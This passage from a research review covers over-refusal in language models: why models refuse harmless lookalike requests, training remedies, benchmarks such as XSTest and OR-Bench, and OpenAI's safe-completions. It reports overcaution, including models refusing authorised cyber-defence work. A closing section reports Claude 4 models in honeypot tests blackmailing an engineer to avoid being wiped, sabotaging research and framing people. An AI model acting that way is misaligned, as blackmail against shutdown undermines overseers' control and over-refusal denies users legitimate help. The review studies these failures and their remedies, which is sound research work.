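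Kim and Kim ran further tests to find out what was wrong with the refusal sentence. They cut each reason to one sentence, about as long as a stock refusal, and the advantage remained, so length did not explain it. Then they put "Thank you for asking!" before every reason. The phrase refuses nothing, but Llama now answered only 45 per cent of the lookalikes, down from 65 per cent. When they replaced the standard refusal with 15 differently worded ones, it answered 55 per cent. Much of the problem therefore seems to come from using the same opening every time. If a model has learned to begin every response to a harmful request the same way, a few suspicious words in a harmless request may be enough to trigger that opening.

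They also added the refusal sentence to only the roughly 51 training responses whose requests contained a particular word, and left the other responses as reasons without it. They then tested the model on harmless requests containing each word.

| Word | Answered, reasons only | Answered, refusal sentence added for this word |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | 80% | 70% |
| Kill | 82% | 76% |
| Money | 60% | 36% |
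| Steal | 64% | 52% |
| Shoot | 88% | 72% |

Only 6 points of the 24-point drop for "money" are specific to that word, which is three of the 50 test requests. The share of requests about money that the model answered also fell to 42 per cent when the refusal sentence was attached to any of the other four words. The results for "shoot" are clearer, because the other four versions of the model all answered at least 88 per cent of the "shoot" requests.

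The advantage of giving only reasons also appeared in models with 70 and 72 billion parameters, and with up to 2,048 safety examples. It appeared even without fine-tuning, when Kim and Kim put two safety examples in the prompt. Llama then answered 83 per cent of lookalikes when the examples gave only reasons, and 59 per cent when they also included refusal sentences.

### How one training step affects other requests

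Lu and colleagues trace over-refusal to the way training changes a network. Write g(x, y) for the gradient of the loss ℓ(x, y), the direction in the model's parameters along which that loss rises fastest. A training step moves the parameters a small distance η in the opposite direction. In simplified form, a step on a harmful request x paired with a refusal raises the log-probability of refusing another request x′ by about

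η · g(x′, refusal) · g(x, refusal)

The dot product of the two gradients is large when they point in similar directions. Suppose the model has only two parameters and η is 0.1. If the gradient for refusing a harmful request is (3, 1), a step raises the log-probability of refusing that request by 0.1 × (9 + 1) = 1. The same step raises the log-probability of refusing a harmless lookalike with the gradient (2, 1) by 0.7, and of refusing a request for a poem with the gradient (0, 1) by only 0.1.

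Lu and colleagues estimated these similarities for 25 harmful requests, 25 harmless lookalikes and 25 ordinary requests. The harmful requests and the lookalikes were very similar before ordinary refusal training and stayed that way throughout, so the training did not teach the model to separate them. They conclude that the similarity comes from pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, before it learns to refuse.

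Their remedy adds a stage before refusal training. It uses a contrastive loss, which pushes the hidden states of harmful requests and harmless lookalikes apart and pulls requests of the same kind together. They apply the loss at a middle layer and leave the later layers unchanged. The examples are 500 harmful requests and 250 lookalikes, without any responses. They compared this method with ordinary refusal training, and with the simpler remedy of adding answered lookalikes to the training data:

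| Model and training | Lookalikes answered | Harmful requests handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 34% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, lookalikes added | 53% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, contrastive stage | 71% | 94% |
| Llama 3, ordinary | 59% | 93% |
| Llama 3, lookalikes added | 59% | 91% |
| Llama 3, contrastive stage | 85% | 91% |

The lookalikes in this test were not among the training examples. The contrastive stage somewhat weakened Llama 3's general abilities. Its score on one set of science questions fell from 56 to 51 per cent, and another model rated its answers above those of the ordinary version in only 46 per cent of comparisons.

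Adding lookalikes did not help Llama 3 here, whereas Xue and colleagues' matched examples helped a great deal. The most likely reason is that the examples differed. Lu and colleagues' lookalikes came from an existing test, so they did not correspond to particular harmful requests in the training data, and they made up only about 1 per cent of the mixture. Xue and colleagues derived each example from a harmful training request and used no other harmless examples. Xue and colleagues' results with looser paraphrases suggest that unmatched lookalikes would have helped much less.

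Similarity between requests cannot fully explain over-refusal either, since Kim and Kim reduced it without changing any requests. This is consistent with the formula, because each gradient depends on the response as well as the request. If the responses to harmful requests all begin the same way, their gradients have more in common.

### When the correct answer is in the training data

Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, asked why models still refuse harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, even after training on such prompts with correct answers. They found that the gradients of harmful examples are very similar to one another and concentrated in a few directions, which they attribute partly to how repetitive refusals are. Training steps on different harmful examples therefore tend to reinforce one another. The gradients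 of harmless examples are more spread out.

What matters for a lookalike x′ is whether these steps favour refusing it over answering it. A step on a harmful request x changes the difference between the log-probabilities of the two responses by about

η · [g(x′, refusal) − g(x′, answer)] · g(x, refusal)

In the two-parameter example, suppose the gradient for answering the lookalike is (1, −1). The step on the harmful request raises the log-probability of answering by 0.1 × (3 − 1) = 0.2 and that of refusing by 0.7, so refusal gains 0.5 relative to answering. In Llama 2, Chen and colleagues found that the gradients of harmful examples were more similar to those for refusing lookalikes than to those for answering them.

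Their method, GOAL, leaves the harmful examples' gradients unchanged and adjusts those of the lookalikes. It finds the ten main directions of the harmful gradients and removes the components along them from the gradient for answering each lookalike. For example, if the only harmful direction is (3, 1), a lookalike gradient of (1, −1) becomes (0.4, −1.2), which is at right angles to (3, 1). A small step using the adjusted gradient then makes the correct answer to the lookalike more likely and leaves the probability of refusing the harmful request almost unchanged. GOAL also includes a contrastive loss similar to Lu and colleagues'.

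They trained Llama 2 on 200 harmful requests, 200 ordinary ones and 100 lookalikes:

| Training | Difficult lookalikes answered | Lookalikes from a new source answered | Harmful requests handled safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 26% | 76% | 99.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66% | 92% | 97.9% |
| Lu and colleagues' contrastive stage | 73% | 92% | 96.5% |
| GOAL, gradient adjustment only | 72% | 94% | 98.1% |
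| GOAL, contrastive loss only | 69% | 94% | 98.5% |
| GOAL, both | 77% | 97% | 98.6% |

Ordinary fine-tuning accounted for 40 of the 51 points gained on the difficult lookalikes. This supports Xue and colleagues' view that harmless examples near the boundary matter. Lookalikes made up a fifth of this mixture, which suggests that the proportion of such examples matters too. But in Google's Gemma model, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the share of difficult lookalikes answered from 62 to 58 per cent, while GOAL raised it to 70 per cent.

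Chen and colleagues say they have not shown that the effect on gradients is the only cause of over-refusal. Their main tests covered models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and mostly English requests.

### Does the model mistake harmless requests for harmful ones?

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, conclude that a model that refuses a harmless request represents it internally as harmful. They trained simple classifiers to tell 100 harmful requests from 100 ordinary ones by a model's hidden states. The classifiers did this well, but they also labelled as harmful most of the harmless requests that models tend to refuse. The classifiers may have made these errors only because their training included no harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

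*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports nearly the opposite, that wrongly refused requests lay among the requests the model answered. Its experiments also identified a single direction in the hidden states at layer 11 associated with refusing harmful requests, and removing it cut those refusals from 68 to 20 per cent. If wrongly refused requests do lie among the answered ones, a remedy that pushes them away from the harmful ones may address the wrong problem.

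Researchers may disagree partly because they examined different layers. In Chen and colleagues' plots of Llama 2, harmful requests and harmless lookalikes formed distinct groups at layer 13 of 32 but increasingly overlapped in later layers. The model may therefore compute the difference but fail to use it when choosing a response. The evidence is weak, because the plots reduce thousands of dimensions to two, and groups that overlap in two dimensions can still be separate in the full space.

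## Refusal errors measured across language models

A test of refusals needs both harmless requests, to detect over-refusal, and harmful ones, to detect harmful compliance, because a model can avoid one of these errors entirely by answering everything or refusing everything. The results depend heavily on which requests the test designers classify as harmless and which responses they count as refusals.

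### XSTest

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions that share vocabulary with harmful ones, with 25 questions for each of ten types. The types include words with two meanings ("a can of coke"), figures of speech, violence in video games, historical events and the private details of fictional characters. It also contains 200 harmful questions, made by changing the harmless ones as little as possible. For example, "kill a Python process" became "kill a person".

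Three of the researchers labelled the responses by hand, and each response received two labels. A response could be a full refusal, full compliance or a partial refusal, such as one that calls killing time at an airport unsafe and then suggests ways to pass the time. The researchers tested two of the models with and without a system prompt that emphasised safety. A system prompt gives the model standing instructions before the user's request.

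| Model | Harmless: fully refused | Harmless: partly refused | Harmful: fully answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, with safety prompt | 38% | 21.6% | 0% |
| Llama 2, without | 14% | 15.6% | 0% |
| Mistral, with safety prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 3.5% |
| Mistral, without | 0.8% | 0.8% | 64% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% | 0.5% |

The measured refusal rate depends almost as much on the detector as on the model. Röttger and colleagues counted full or partial refusals by hand in 60 per cent of Llama 2's responses with the safety prompt. For the same responses, the rate was 48 per cent using a search for stock phrases and 36 per cent using GPT-4 as judge. The phrase search counted a helpful answer about a dead hamster as a refusal because it began "I'm sorry to hear".

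Röttger and colleagues suspected that words such as "killing" had appeared mostly in unsafe contexts in Llama 2's safety training data. They could not check because the model's developers had not published that data. Later work on refusal triggers by Xue and colleagues supports the idea, but only for models they trained themselves.

### OR-Bench

Newer models soon answered nearly all of XSTest's harmless questions. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, automated the writing so that they could produce harder questions in much larger numbers:

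1. Mixtral, which has few safety restrictions, writes 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories, such as violence, privacy and self-harm.
2. Mixtral rewrites each one as five requests that should be harmless but still sound dangerous.
3. GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro vote on each new request, and it stays if most of them call it safe. A rejected request gets a second chance: a model without safety training answers it, and the request stays if the three judges find the answer safe.

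This produced 80,000 supposedly harmless requests. From these, Cui and colleagues selected a hard subset of about 1,000 that at least three of the largest or newest models had refused. They also made a separate set of about 600 harmful requests. They detected refusals by keyword in the full set and with GPT-4 in the two smaller ones.

The three judges let through 16 per cent of the requests that experts had labelled harmful. Cui and colleagues estimate that up to 1.8 per cent of the requests that pass are harmful. In a set of 80,000, that could be about 1,400 requests, which is more than the hard subset contains. The hard subset was selected from requests that models refused, and models refuse harmful requests more often than harmless ones, so it probably has a higher share of harmful requests than the full set. Some of the refusals counted as errors there may be correct.

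On the hard subset, the largest Llama 2 model refused 96 per cent of harmless requests, while Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 models of the same size refused 38 and 3 per cent. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate fell from 57 to 13 per cent over three releases, but the last release refused only 62 per cent of the harmful requests. Across all 32 models, the rank correlation between refusal rates for harmless and harmful requests was 0.89. Cui and colleagues conclude that most models achieve safety but over-refuse as a result.

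### An audit of 21 open models

In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 models with public weights and reached a different conclusion. Llama 3.3 labelled each response as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer, and a Qwen model relabelled the responses as a check. The table shows some of the results on OR-Bench.

| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
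|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.30% |
| Falcon3-7B | 9.5% | 0% |
| Baichuan2-7B | 5.6% | 13.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.7% |

Airavata, a model from India, often refused harmless requests and often answered harmful ones unsafely. DeepSeek-R1-7B hardly ever refused a harmless request but answered almost a third of the harmful ones unsafely, and Qwen-2.5-7B rarely made either error. The correlation between the two error rates was −0.03, so how often a model refused harmless requests was almost no help in predicting how often it complied with harmful ones.

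### Why the two correlations differ

If every response that isn't a refusal counts as harmful compliance, the 0.89 from OR-Bench corresponds to a correlation of −0.89 between the two errors, because a model that refuses more harmful requests complies with fewer. The audit found −0.03, and this difference needs explaining.

One reason is Airavata, whose over-refusal rate is almost four times the next highest. Without it, the published rates give a correlation of about −0.4. Twenty unrelated pairs of rates would give a correlation that large about one time in twelve, so this is only weak evidence of a trade-off. Rank correlation, the measure Cui and colleagues used, is less sensitive to extreme values and is about −0.3 for all 21 models. Airavata therefore explains why the audit's figure is so close to zero, but not most of the gap between the studies.

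The requests also differ. Cui and colleagues calculated their correlation on the hard subset, of which Llama-3-8B refused 69 per cent. The audit used the full set, of which the model refused 11 per cent. If the hard subset contains many harmful requests mislabelled as harmless, models that are good at refusing harmful requests will appear to over-refuse, which raises the correlation.

The audit and OR-Bench also score safe answers to harmful requests differently. If somebody asks for reasons to despise a group and the model explains why the premise is false, the audit counts the answer as safe, but OR-Bench counts it against the model's safety because the model did not refuse. A model that often responds this way will therefore seem permissive in OR-Bench and well behaved in the audit.

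The choice of models may matter most to how the two error rates correlate. Suppose a model gives each request a danger score and refuses those above a cut-off. With one cut-off it refuses 70 per cent of harmful requests and 10 per cent of harmless ones. With a lower cut-off it refuses 90 per cent and 40 per cent, so it wrongly permits fewer requests but wrongly refuses more. A second model whose scores better separate harmful from harmless requests might refuse 95 per cent of the harmful ones and only 5 per cent of the harmless ones. If models differ mainly in their cut-offs, the two error rates will have a strong negative correlation. If they also differ in how well they separate requests, the correlation can be weak or even positive.

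When Cui and colleagues told models to be both helpful and safe, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused about 35 percentage points more of the harmful requests but 55 points more of the harmless ones. A large Mistral model refused about 20 points more of the harmful requests and only 10 points more of the harmless ones. The audit includes small regional models as well as large ones from leading developers, so the models probably vary a great deal in how well they separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Its result shows that a refusal rate is a poor measure of safety across models, but not that a developer can reduce one kind of error in a given model without increasing the other.

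### How reliable the rates are

A model's refusal rate on one test may not predict its rate on another. Airavata refused 41 per cent of OR-Bench's harmless requests but less than 2 per cent of XSTest's. Teuken, a European model, refused 5 per cent on OR-Bench, 11 per cent on XSTest and 32 per cent on ToxiGen, a set of statements about demographic groups.

Harmful compliance is harder to measure than over-refusal. OR-Bench has only 655 harmful requests, so Qwen-2.5-7B's rate of 0.16 per cent amounts to about one unsafe answer. The Llama and Qwen judges' estimates had a correlation of 0.99 for over-refusal but only 0.36 for harmful compliance. Their ratings differed mostly on answers that combined help with a disclaimer. For Llama-3.1-8B on ToxiGen, harmful compliance was 0.11 per cent according to the Llama judge and 1.12 per cent according to the Qwen judge.

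Al Hasan and Biswas report that one of them checked 50 cases where the judges disagreed, and agreed with the Llama judge in 47 and the Qwen judge in 41. Those numbers can't both be right, because a label can't match two judges who disagree, so the two counts can't add up to more than 50.

They also argue that refusal behaviour is stable within model families, which would suggest that training after pretraining matters more than size or architecture. The evidence for stability is mixed. Qwen models refused few harmless requests in every generation, but over-refusal on OR-Bench fell from 11.1 per cent in Llama-3-8B to 3.7 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. The difference between the two families was not statistically significant for either error.

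### Uneven treatment of demographic groups

ToxiGen contains about 125,000 harmful and 125,000 harmless statements about 13 groups. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6 per cent of the harmless ones overall, but 16.3 per cent of those about Jewish people and 11.5 per cent of those about Latinos. When a user wrote that they loved their people and were proud to be Jewish, Llama-3-8B replied that it could not give a response that might seem discriminatory.

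Comparing groups by their overall refusal rates can mislead if the share of harmful statements differs between groups. Suppose a model refuses 10 per cent of harmless statements and 30 per cent of harmful ones, whichever group they mention. It then refuses 22 per cent of all statements about a group if 60 per cent of those statements are harmful, but 20 per cent if half are. Al Hasan and Biswas correct for this by giving every group the same mix of harmful and harmless statements. For Llama-3-8B, the correction changes no group's refusal rate by more than about 1.2 percentage points.

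They conclude that models protect racial and religious groups better than disabled people. Their own figures for harmful compliance support this clearly only for Airavata:

| Model | Mental disability | Physical disability | Jewish people | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 8.99% | 3.95% | 3.69% | 4.58% |
| Jais-7B | 2.52% | 2.08% | 2.54% | 3.80% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.05% | 0.08% | 0.59% | 0.13% |
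| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.06% | 0.07% | 0.19% | 0.20% |

DeepSeek-R1-7B gave unsafe answers to statements about mental disability less often than to those about any other group. Many of the models treat groups unevenly, but they do not share a pattern.

Al Hasan and Biswas suggest that safety training contains many labelled attacks on prominent groups and few on disabled people. They did not examine any training data and accept that they cannot verify this from the models' behaviour, but they call it the simplest explanation because the gap appears across models from different developers. That argument is weak, since most of the models lack the gap. A direct test of whether coverage causes the differences would train copies of one model on data that differ only in the number of examples about each group, then compare their errors.

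### Requests from cyber defenders

Some requests are harmless only because of who is asking. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 requests from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The organisers had authorised all this work, so Campbell and colleagues counted every refusal as an error. They tested the 2024 models Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3.

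The models refused 12.2 per cent of the requests overall. If a request contained one of 11 words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", the rate was 30.5 per cent, compared with 11.2 per cent for the rest, or 2.72 times as high. Refusals were most common for some of the most important defensive tasks:

| Task | Refused |
|---|---|
| Securing a system's configuration | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
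| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |

Campbell and colleagues describe the requests without the security words as equivalent in meaning, but they were different requests rather than rewordings. Some of the 2.72-fold difference may therefore come from differences in the tasks. The words alone also predict refusals poorly. A predictor that used only the security words and claims of authorisation had a 0.57 chance of ranking a randomly chosen refused request above a randomly chosen answered one, where guessing gives 0.5. A predictor that used a numerical representation of the whole request's meaning had a 0.83 chance. The models probably respond to a request's general resemblance to an attack, and the words contribute to that resemblance.

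The models refused more often when a request claimed that the work was authorised. They refused 21.8 per cent of requests with phrases such as "blue team", the usual name for defenders, and 11.6 per cent of the others. When Campbell and colleagues removed these phrases from the first group, the rate fell to 13.7 per cent. They suggest that models may associate claims of authorisation with attempts at deception. The highest refusal rate in the study, 50 per cent, was for requests with both a security word and a claim of authorisation, but the published percentages imply that there were only about ten of these.

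All of these rates are probably too high. In a sample of 200 responses, the automatic detector found refusals in 50 per cent and human readers in 35 per cent. The comparisons between groups still hold if the detector overcounts equally in each.

A defender and an attacker may send the same words, and a model given only those words has to treat the two alike. More examples of harmless requests cannot fix this, because the correct label depends on information that is not in the request. The developer can give the model reliable information about the user or find an answer that is acceptable whoever is asking.

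### Safe requests in longer conversations

Context can also come from earlier in the conversation. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) uses 30 scenarios, such as a world of magic or an ethics seminar, with 20 requests in each. Every request is safe within its scenario, though many would be unsafe outside it. In a separate single-turn test, DeepSeek-R1 fully or partly refused only 3.9 per cent of harmless requests. In the scenarios, it fully answered 70 per cent of the first five requests but only 56 per cent of all 20, which implies about 51 per cent for the last fifteen. Qwen2-VL, which also handles images, fully answered just under 40 per cent of the first five and 27 per cent of all 20.

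Yuan, Nie and colleagues attribute the decline to the models' weakening use of context. But their procedure supplied the scenario only with the first request, and later turns included at most the four latest responses, so by the sixth request even the first response had dropped out. A model may then have had little evidence that a question about assassination concerned wizards, and refusing it might have been reasonable. The results show that models can lose track of what makes a request safe, but the test procedure caused some of that loss.

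### Training on the answer instead of the request

With "safe-completions", OpenAI tries to find answers that are safe whoever is asking. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company used them to train GPT-5. OpenAI's earlier refusal training taught models to judge the request and then either comply fully or refuse.

Two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance illustrate the weakness. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered the one worded like an engineering exercise and refused the one that began "Tell me how to light". GPT-5 withheld the figures when given the engineering version, but directed the user to safety standards and the manufacturer's data and offered a circuit template without numbers.

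The training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from examples to choose between a direct answer, a safe completion that keeps to general guidance, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. In the second, reinforcement learning rewards each response with

r = h · s

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. A serious violation of the content policy has s = 0, a minor one has a value in between, and a response that follows the policy has s = 1. Helpfulness can be direct, when the response does what the user asked, or indirect, when it gives a clear reason for declining and a useful alternative.

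Suppose a user asks about something that is dangerous in full detail, and four possible responses have these scores:

| Response | h | s | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| General guidance | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Guidance with one borderline detail | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

If the reward were the sum of the safety and helpfulness scores, full instructions would receive almost as much as a bare refusal. When the scores are multiplied instead, no amount of helpfulness can make up for a serious violation, and a bare refusal receives little because better safe responses exist. But the last row shows that a minor violation can still increase the reward if it makes the answer much more helpful. Multiplying the scores prevents this only if the safety score falls steeply enough near the limit.

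OpenAI also changed its policy on illegal acts. Previously, the model was supposed to refuse requests that too closely resembled a request for advice or instructions. The test is now whether the response would make harm materially easier. The one exception is that the model should decline to give even general information if the user states a clear intention to cause harm.

### Comparison with refusal training

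Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues compared two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5, which differ in many ways besides safety training. The researchers used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four responses to each, and another model graded the responses.

In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made responses safer when the user's intention was unclear. Safety was about the same for clearly harmless and clearly malicious requests. Among the safe responses, helpfulness rose slightly for unclear and harmless requests, and by more than a point on a scale from 1 to 4 for malicious ones. Much of the larger gain may come from replacing bare refusals, which score 1, with safety advice or suitable alternatives, which score 2 or 3.

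GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on requests with unclear intent and by 10 points on malicious ones. These gains are larger than those in the controlled comparison, but they may come partly from GPT-5's greater general ability.

Human reviewers also judged responses to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy. Their judgements are a useful check because the automatic safety grader applied the same kind of policy that the training rewarded.

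| Model | Responses rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training, controlled | 87% | 30% |
| Safe-completion training, controlled | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 56% |

The helpfulness figures come from direct comparisons within each pair, and the remaining cases were ties.

### The errors that remain

Reviewers still rated about one in ten of GPT-5's responses unsafe or borderline unsafe. In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training also made the model slightly less safe on malicious requests about illegal acts, according to the automatic grader's scores. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues say these additional failures are probably less severe.

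Their results on severity support this. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the two controlled versions were about equally safe, but the one with safe-completion training was about half a point more helpful. Among unsafe responses to these prompts, the potential harm was moderate or high in 42.7 per cent of o3's and 14.7 per cent of GPT-5's, an improvement that a simple count of unsafe answers would not show.

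The method may also hide some wrongly forbidden help. GPT-5 doesn't give the ignition figures to a licensed technician who legitimately needs them, but a test that counts only refusals might score its general guidance as an answer. The helpfulness scale captures some of this loss, because a partial answer scores 3 and a full one 4. For medical questions, *Health-ORSC-Bench*, by Zhang, Huang and colleagues, similarly measures the quality of safe completions as well as over-refusal.

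Both parts of the reward depend only on the prompt and the final response, so neither scores what an agent does with its tools before it replies. This gap matters when safety training consists mainly of conversations.

### Frontier models in 2026

Developers now report both errors in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic reports very low over-refusal for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on prompts about its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias. It reports that Claude Opus 5 has one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model and consistently gives harmless responses to harmful requests.

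Refusal errors are still difficult to avoid in cybersecurity. In tests of Claude Sonnet 5 as a coding assistant, Anthropic found that it refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses prohibited cyber requests more reliably than GPT-5.6 Sol, but its figure does not measure how often the model refuses harmless requests.

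Safeguards outside the model also affect users. Fable 5 has separate classifiers, programs that detect risky requests and pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing company Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100 per cent of biology and cybersecurity questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, it refused about 35 per cent of the tasks, including science questions that the classifiers had flagged as biology or cybersecurity. A model can therefore have a low over-refusal rate on general prompts and still refuse almost every question in a particular field.

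Anthropic says the classifiers for Fable 5.1 produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. The company accepts that the classifiers will block some harmless uses, because the model's greater cyber abilities require a wider safety margin.

OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of requests with both harmful and legitimate uses when they come from accounts flagged as potentially high risk. Whether the model refuses a request therefore depends on the account as well as the wording. If the system flags a defender's account by mistake, the model will refuse more of the defender's requests, even harmless ones.

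## Claude 4: safety training on chats, misconduct in agent tasks

Refusal training and safe-completions both teach a model how to answer a user. An agent also reads files, sends emails and runs programs, and it may come across a chance to do harm that nobody asked for. Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models on safety data that consisted almost entirely of chats without tool use. That had been enough for earlier models, which people mostly used for chat, but in fictional agent tasks the Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic looked for the cause and changed its training.

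### An email agent facing a wipe

In one scenario, Claude handles an organisation's email and has instructions to serve American interests. It learns from the emails that a man called Kyle is about to wipe the system, with approval from the top of the organisation, and that he is having an affair. Claude can accept the wipe, object to it or threaten to expose the affair. In a typical case of blackmail, Claude called the threat an "ethical gray area" in its reasoning, then argued that it could no longer pursue its goal if it were decommissioned.

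Researchers call tests like this honeypots because they offer a model a tempting opportunity to misbehave. Kutasov and colleagues averaged their main results over three honeypots, in which the model could blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of runs.

These scenarios are invented, and when Anthropic published the original blackmail experiments in 2025, it had seen no such conduct in real use. The tests could still understate the problem, because Claude misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test than when it stated that the situation was real.

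### Three possible causes

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations:

1. The safety training accidentally rewarded this kind of behaviour.
2. Training for other abilities taught the model habits that carried over badly.
3. The safety training did not cover such situations, so the model fell back on habits from pretraining.

They think the third is largely responsible. On this account, the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it as a fictional AI might. Much of what it learned about AI in pretraining probably came from science fiction, where AIs often behave badly.

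A made-up example shows how this could produce the observed rate. Suppose the model treats the prompt as a story in a third of runs and misbehaves in 66 per cent of those. In the other runs, it follows its safety training and never misbehaves. The overall rate is then 22 per cent. The developer could cut this to 3 per cent by changing the model's idea of how a fictional AI behaves, so that it misbehaves in only 9 per cent of the story runs. Broader safety training could also cut the rate to 3 per cent if it led the model to treat the prompt as a story in only one run in 22.

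The most direct evidence for the third explanation comes from changing the AI's name in the research sabotage scenario. Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often under randomly chosen names than under the name Claude. This makes sense if safety training had taught good conduct to a character called Claude, and a different name weakened the model's link to that character. But misconduct was still fairly common under the name Claude, so the name can explain only part of the misconduct.

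Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change the habits from pretraining directly. They trained a base model, which has had only pretraining, on 14 million tokens of fictional stories. In these stories, an AI acts in line with Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. They then fine-tuned the model on ordinary chats. It misbehaved significantly less than a model given the same fine-tuning without the stories, even though the stories were not designed around blackmail or the other honeypots.

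Their evidence against the first two explanations comes from reinforcement learning. If training rewarded misconduct, misconduct should have become more common during training, but it fell, even in a model that had received none of the new remedies. These runs used a smaller model and only tasks aimed at harmlessness, so they are better evidence against the first explanation than against the second, which concerns training for other abilities.

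The success of a remedy is also weak evidence about the cause. Stories about well-behaved AI systems might reduce blackmail even if a gap in coverage didn't cause it. The experiments make such a gap a plausible cause, but they don't measure how much of the misconduct it caused.

### Good conduct with and without reasons

To add examples of the missing situations, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios similar to the honeypots, in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They kept about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) in which the AI did not take the unethical option. Fine-tuning Sonnet 4 on these transcripts reduced misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent.

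They also tried choosing the transcripts with the preference model that supplied rewards in Claude's reinforcement learning, but this worked even worse. They believe the preference model, like Claude, was bad at identifying appropriate conduct in these situations.

The researchers then improved the responses by adding an instruction to the system prompt while generating them and removing it before training. The best instruction was to think carefully about the role of AI agents, act openly within society's rules and leave final decisions to humans. The AI still declined to misbehave in every transcript, but it was now more likely to discuss its ethics and values. Training on these transcripts cut misconduct to about 3 per cent.

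Two published examples show the difference. In the first, generated without the instruction, an AI that assesses damage to fishing boats has a chance to sabotage a rival system. Its response is mostly about the safety of the boats and the rival's failures, and it rejects sabotage in a single sentence about its integrity. In the second, generated with the instruction, an AI has a chance to falsify performance data. It explains that it opposes deception and that the change would falsify records, then plans to challenge the flawed performance measure through proper channels.

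One likely reason the plain examples taught so little is that Sonnet 4 already behaved well in 78 per cent of runs, so its ordinary good responses would mostly repeat what it already did. Such responses can also fit several rules. An agent that simply does its task may have judged sabotage wrong, judged it too risky or never considered it. If sabotage later became easy and safe, only an agent that had judged it wrong would reliably refuse.

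The results were similar when every dataset contained 8,000 transcripts, so the number of examples does not explain the improvement. But the experiment does not fully isolate the effect of reasons. The instruction also called for openness and deference to humans, so the new transcripts may have shown better actions as well as better explanations.

### Advice to people with dilemmas

Training on about 85 million tokens of scenarios and well-reasoned responses reduced misconduct to about 1 per cent. Kutasov and colleagues then matched that result with only 3 million tokens of chats in which the user, rather than the model, faces the dilemma. The user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and asks the model for advice.

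For example, a security specialist at a power grid asks whether automatic defences should be allowed to affect more than 10 per cent of the network without human approval. The model declines to name a new limit, because that decision belongs to people who know the grid. It recommends finding out why an earlier automatic response cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests limiting immediate automatic action to low-impact measures that are easy to reverse.

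| Data added to Sonnet 4's training | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, good conduct with better reasoning | 29 million | 3% |
| The same, more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

To produce the advice data, Claude drafted and revised a user's request, answered it with part of the constitution in its instructions, then rewrote the answer to fit the constitution more closely. Leaving out the revision of the requests raised misconduct only to 2 per cent, which was within the margin of error. Leaving out the final rewrite raised it to 19 per cent, almost as high as with no added data.

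The choice of topic therefore produced little of the benefit without carefully written answers. Similarly, in Kim and Kim's smaller-scale experiments with refusals, changing only the responses changed how a model treated new requests.

The advice results also suggest that the lack of tool use in Claude 4's safety data does not fully explain its misconduct. The advice data contained no tool use either, yet it nearly eliminated misconduct in tasks that required tools, while 10,000 examples that closely resembled the tests had little effect. A better explanation may be that the original chats did not teach the model how to reason about conflicts between a goal and a norm. A model that had learned this from advising people could apply it when it faced such a conflict itself.

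### Why a near-zero score was misleading

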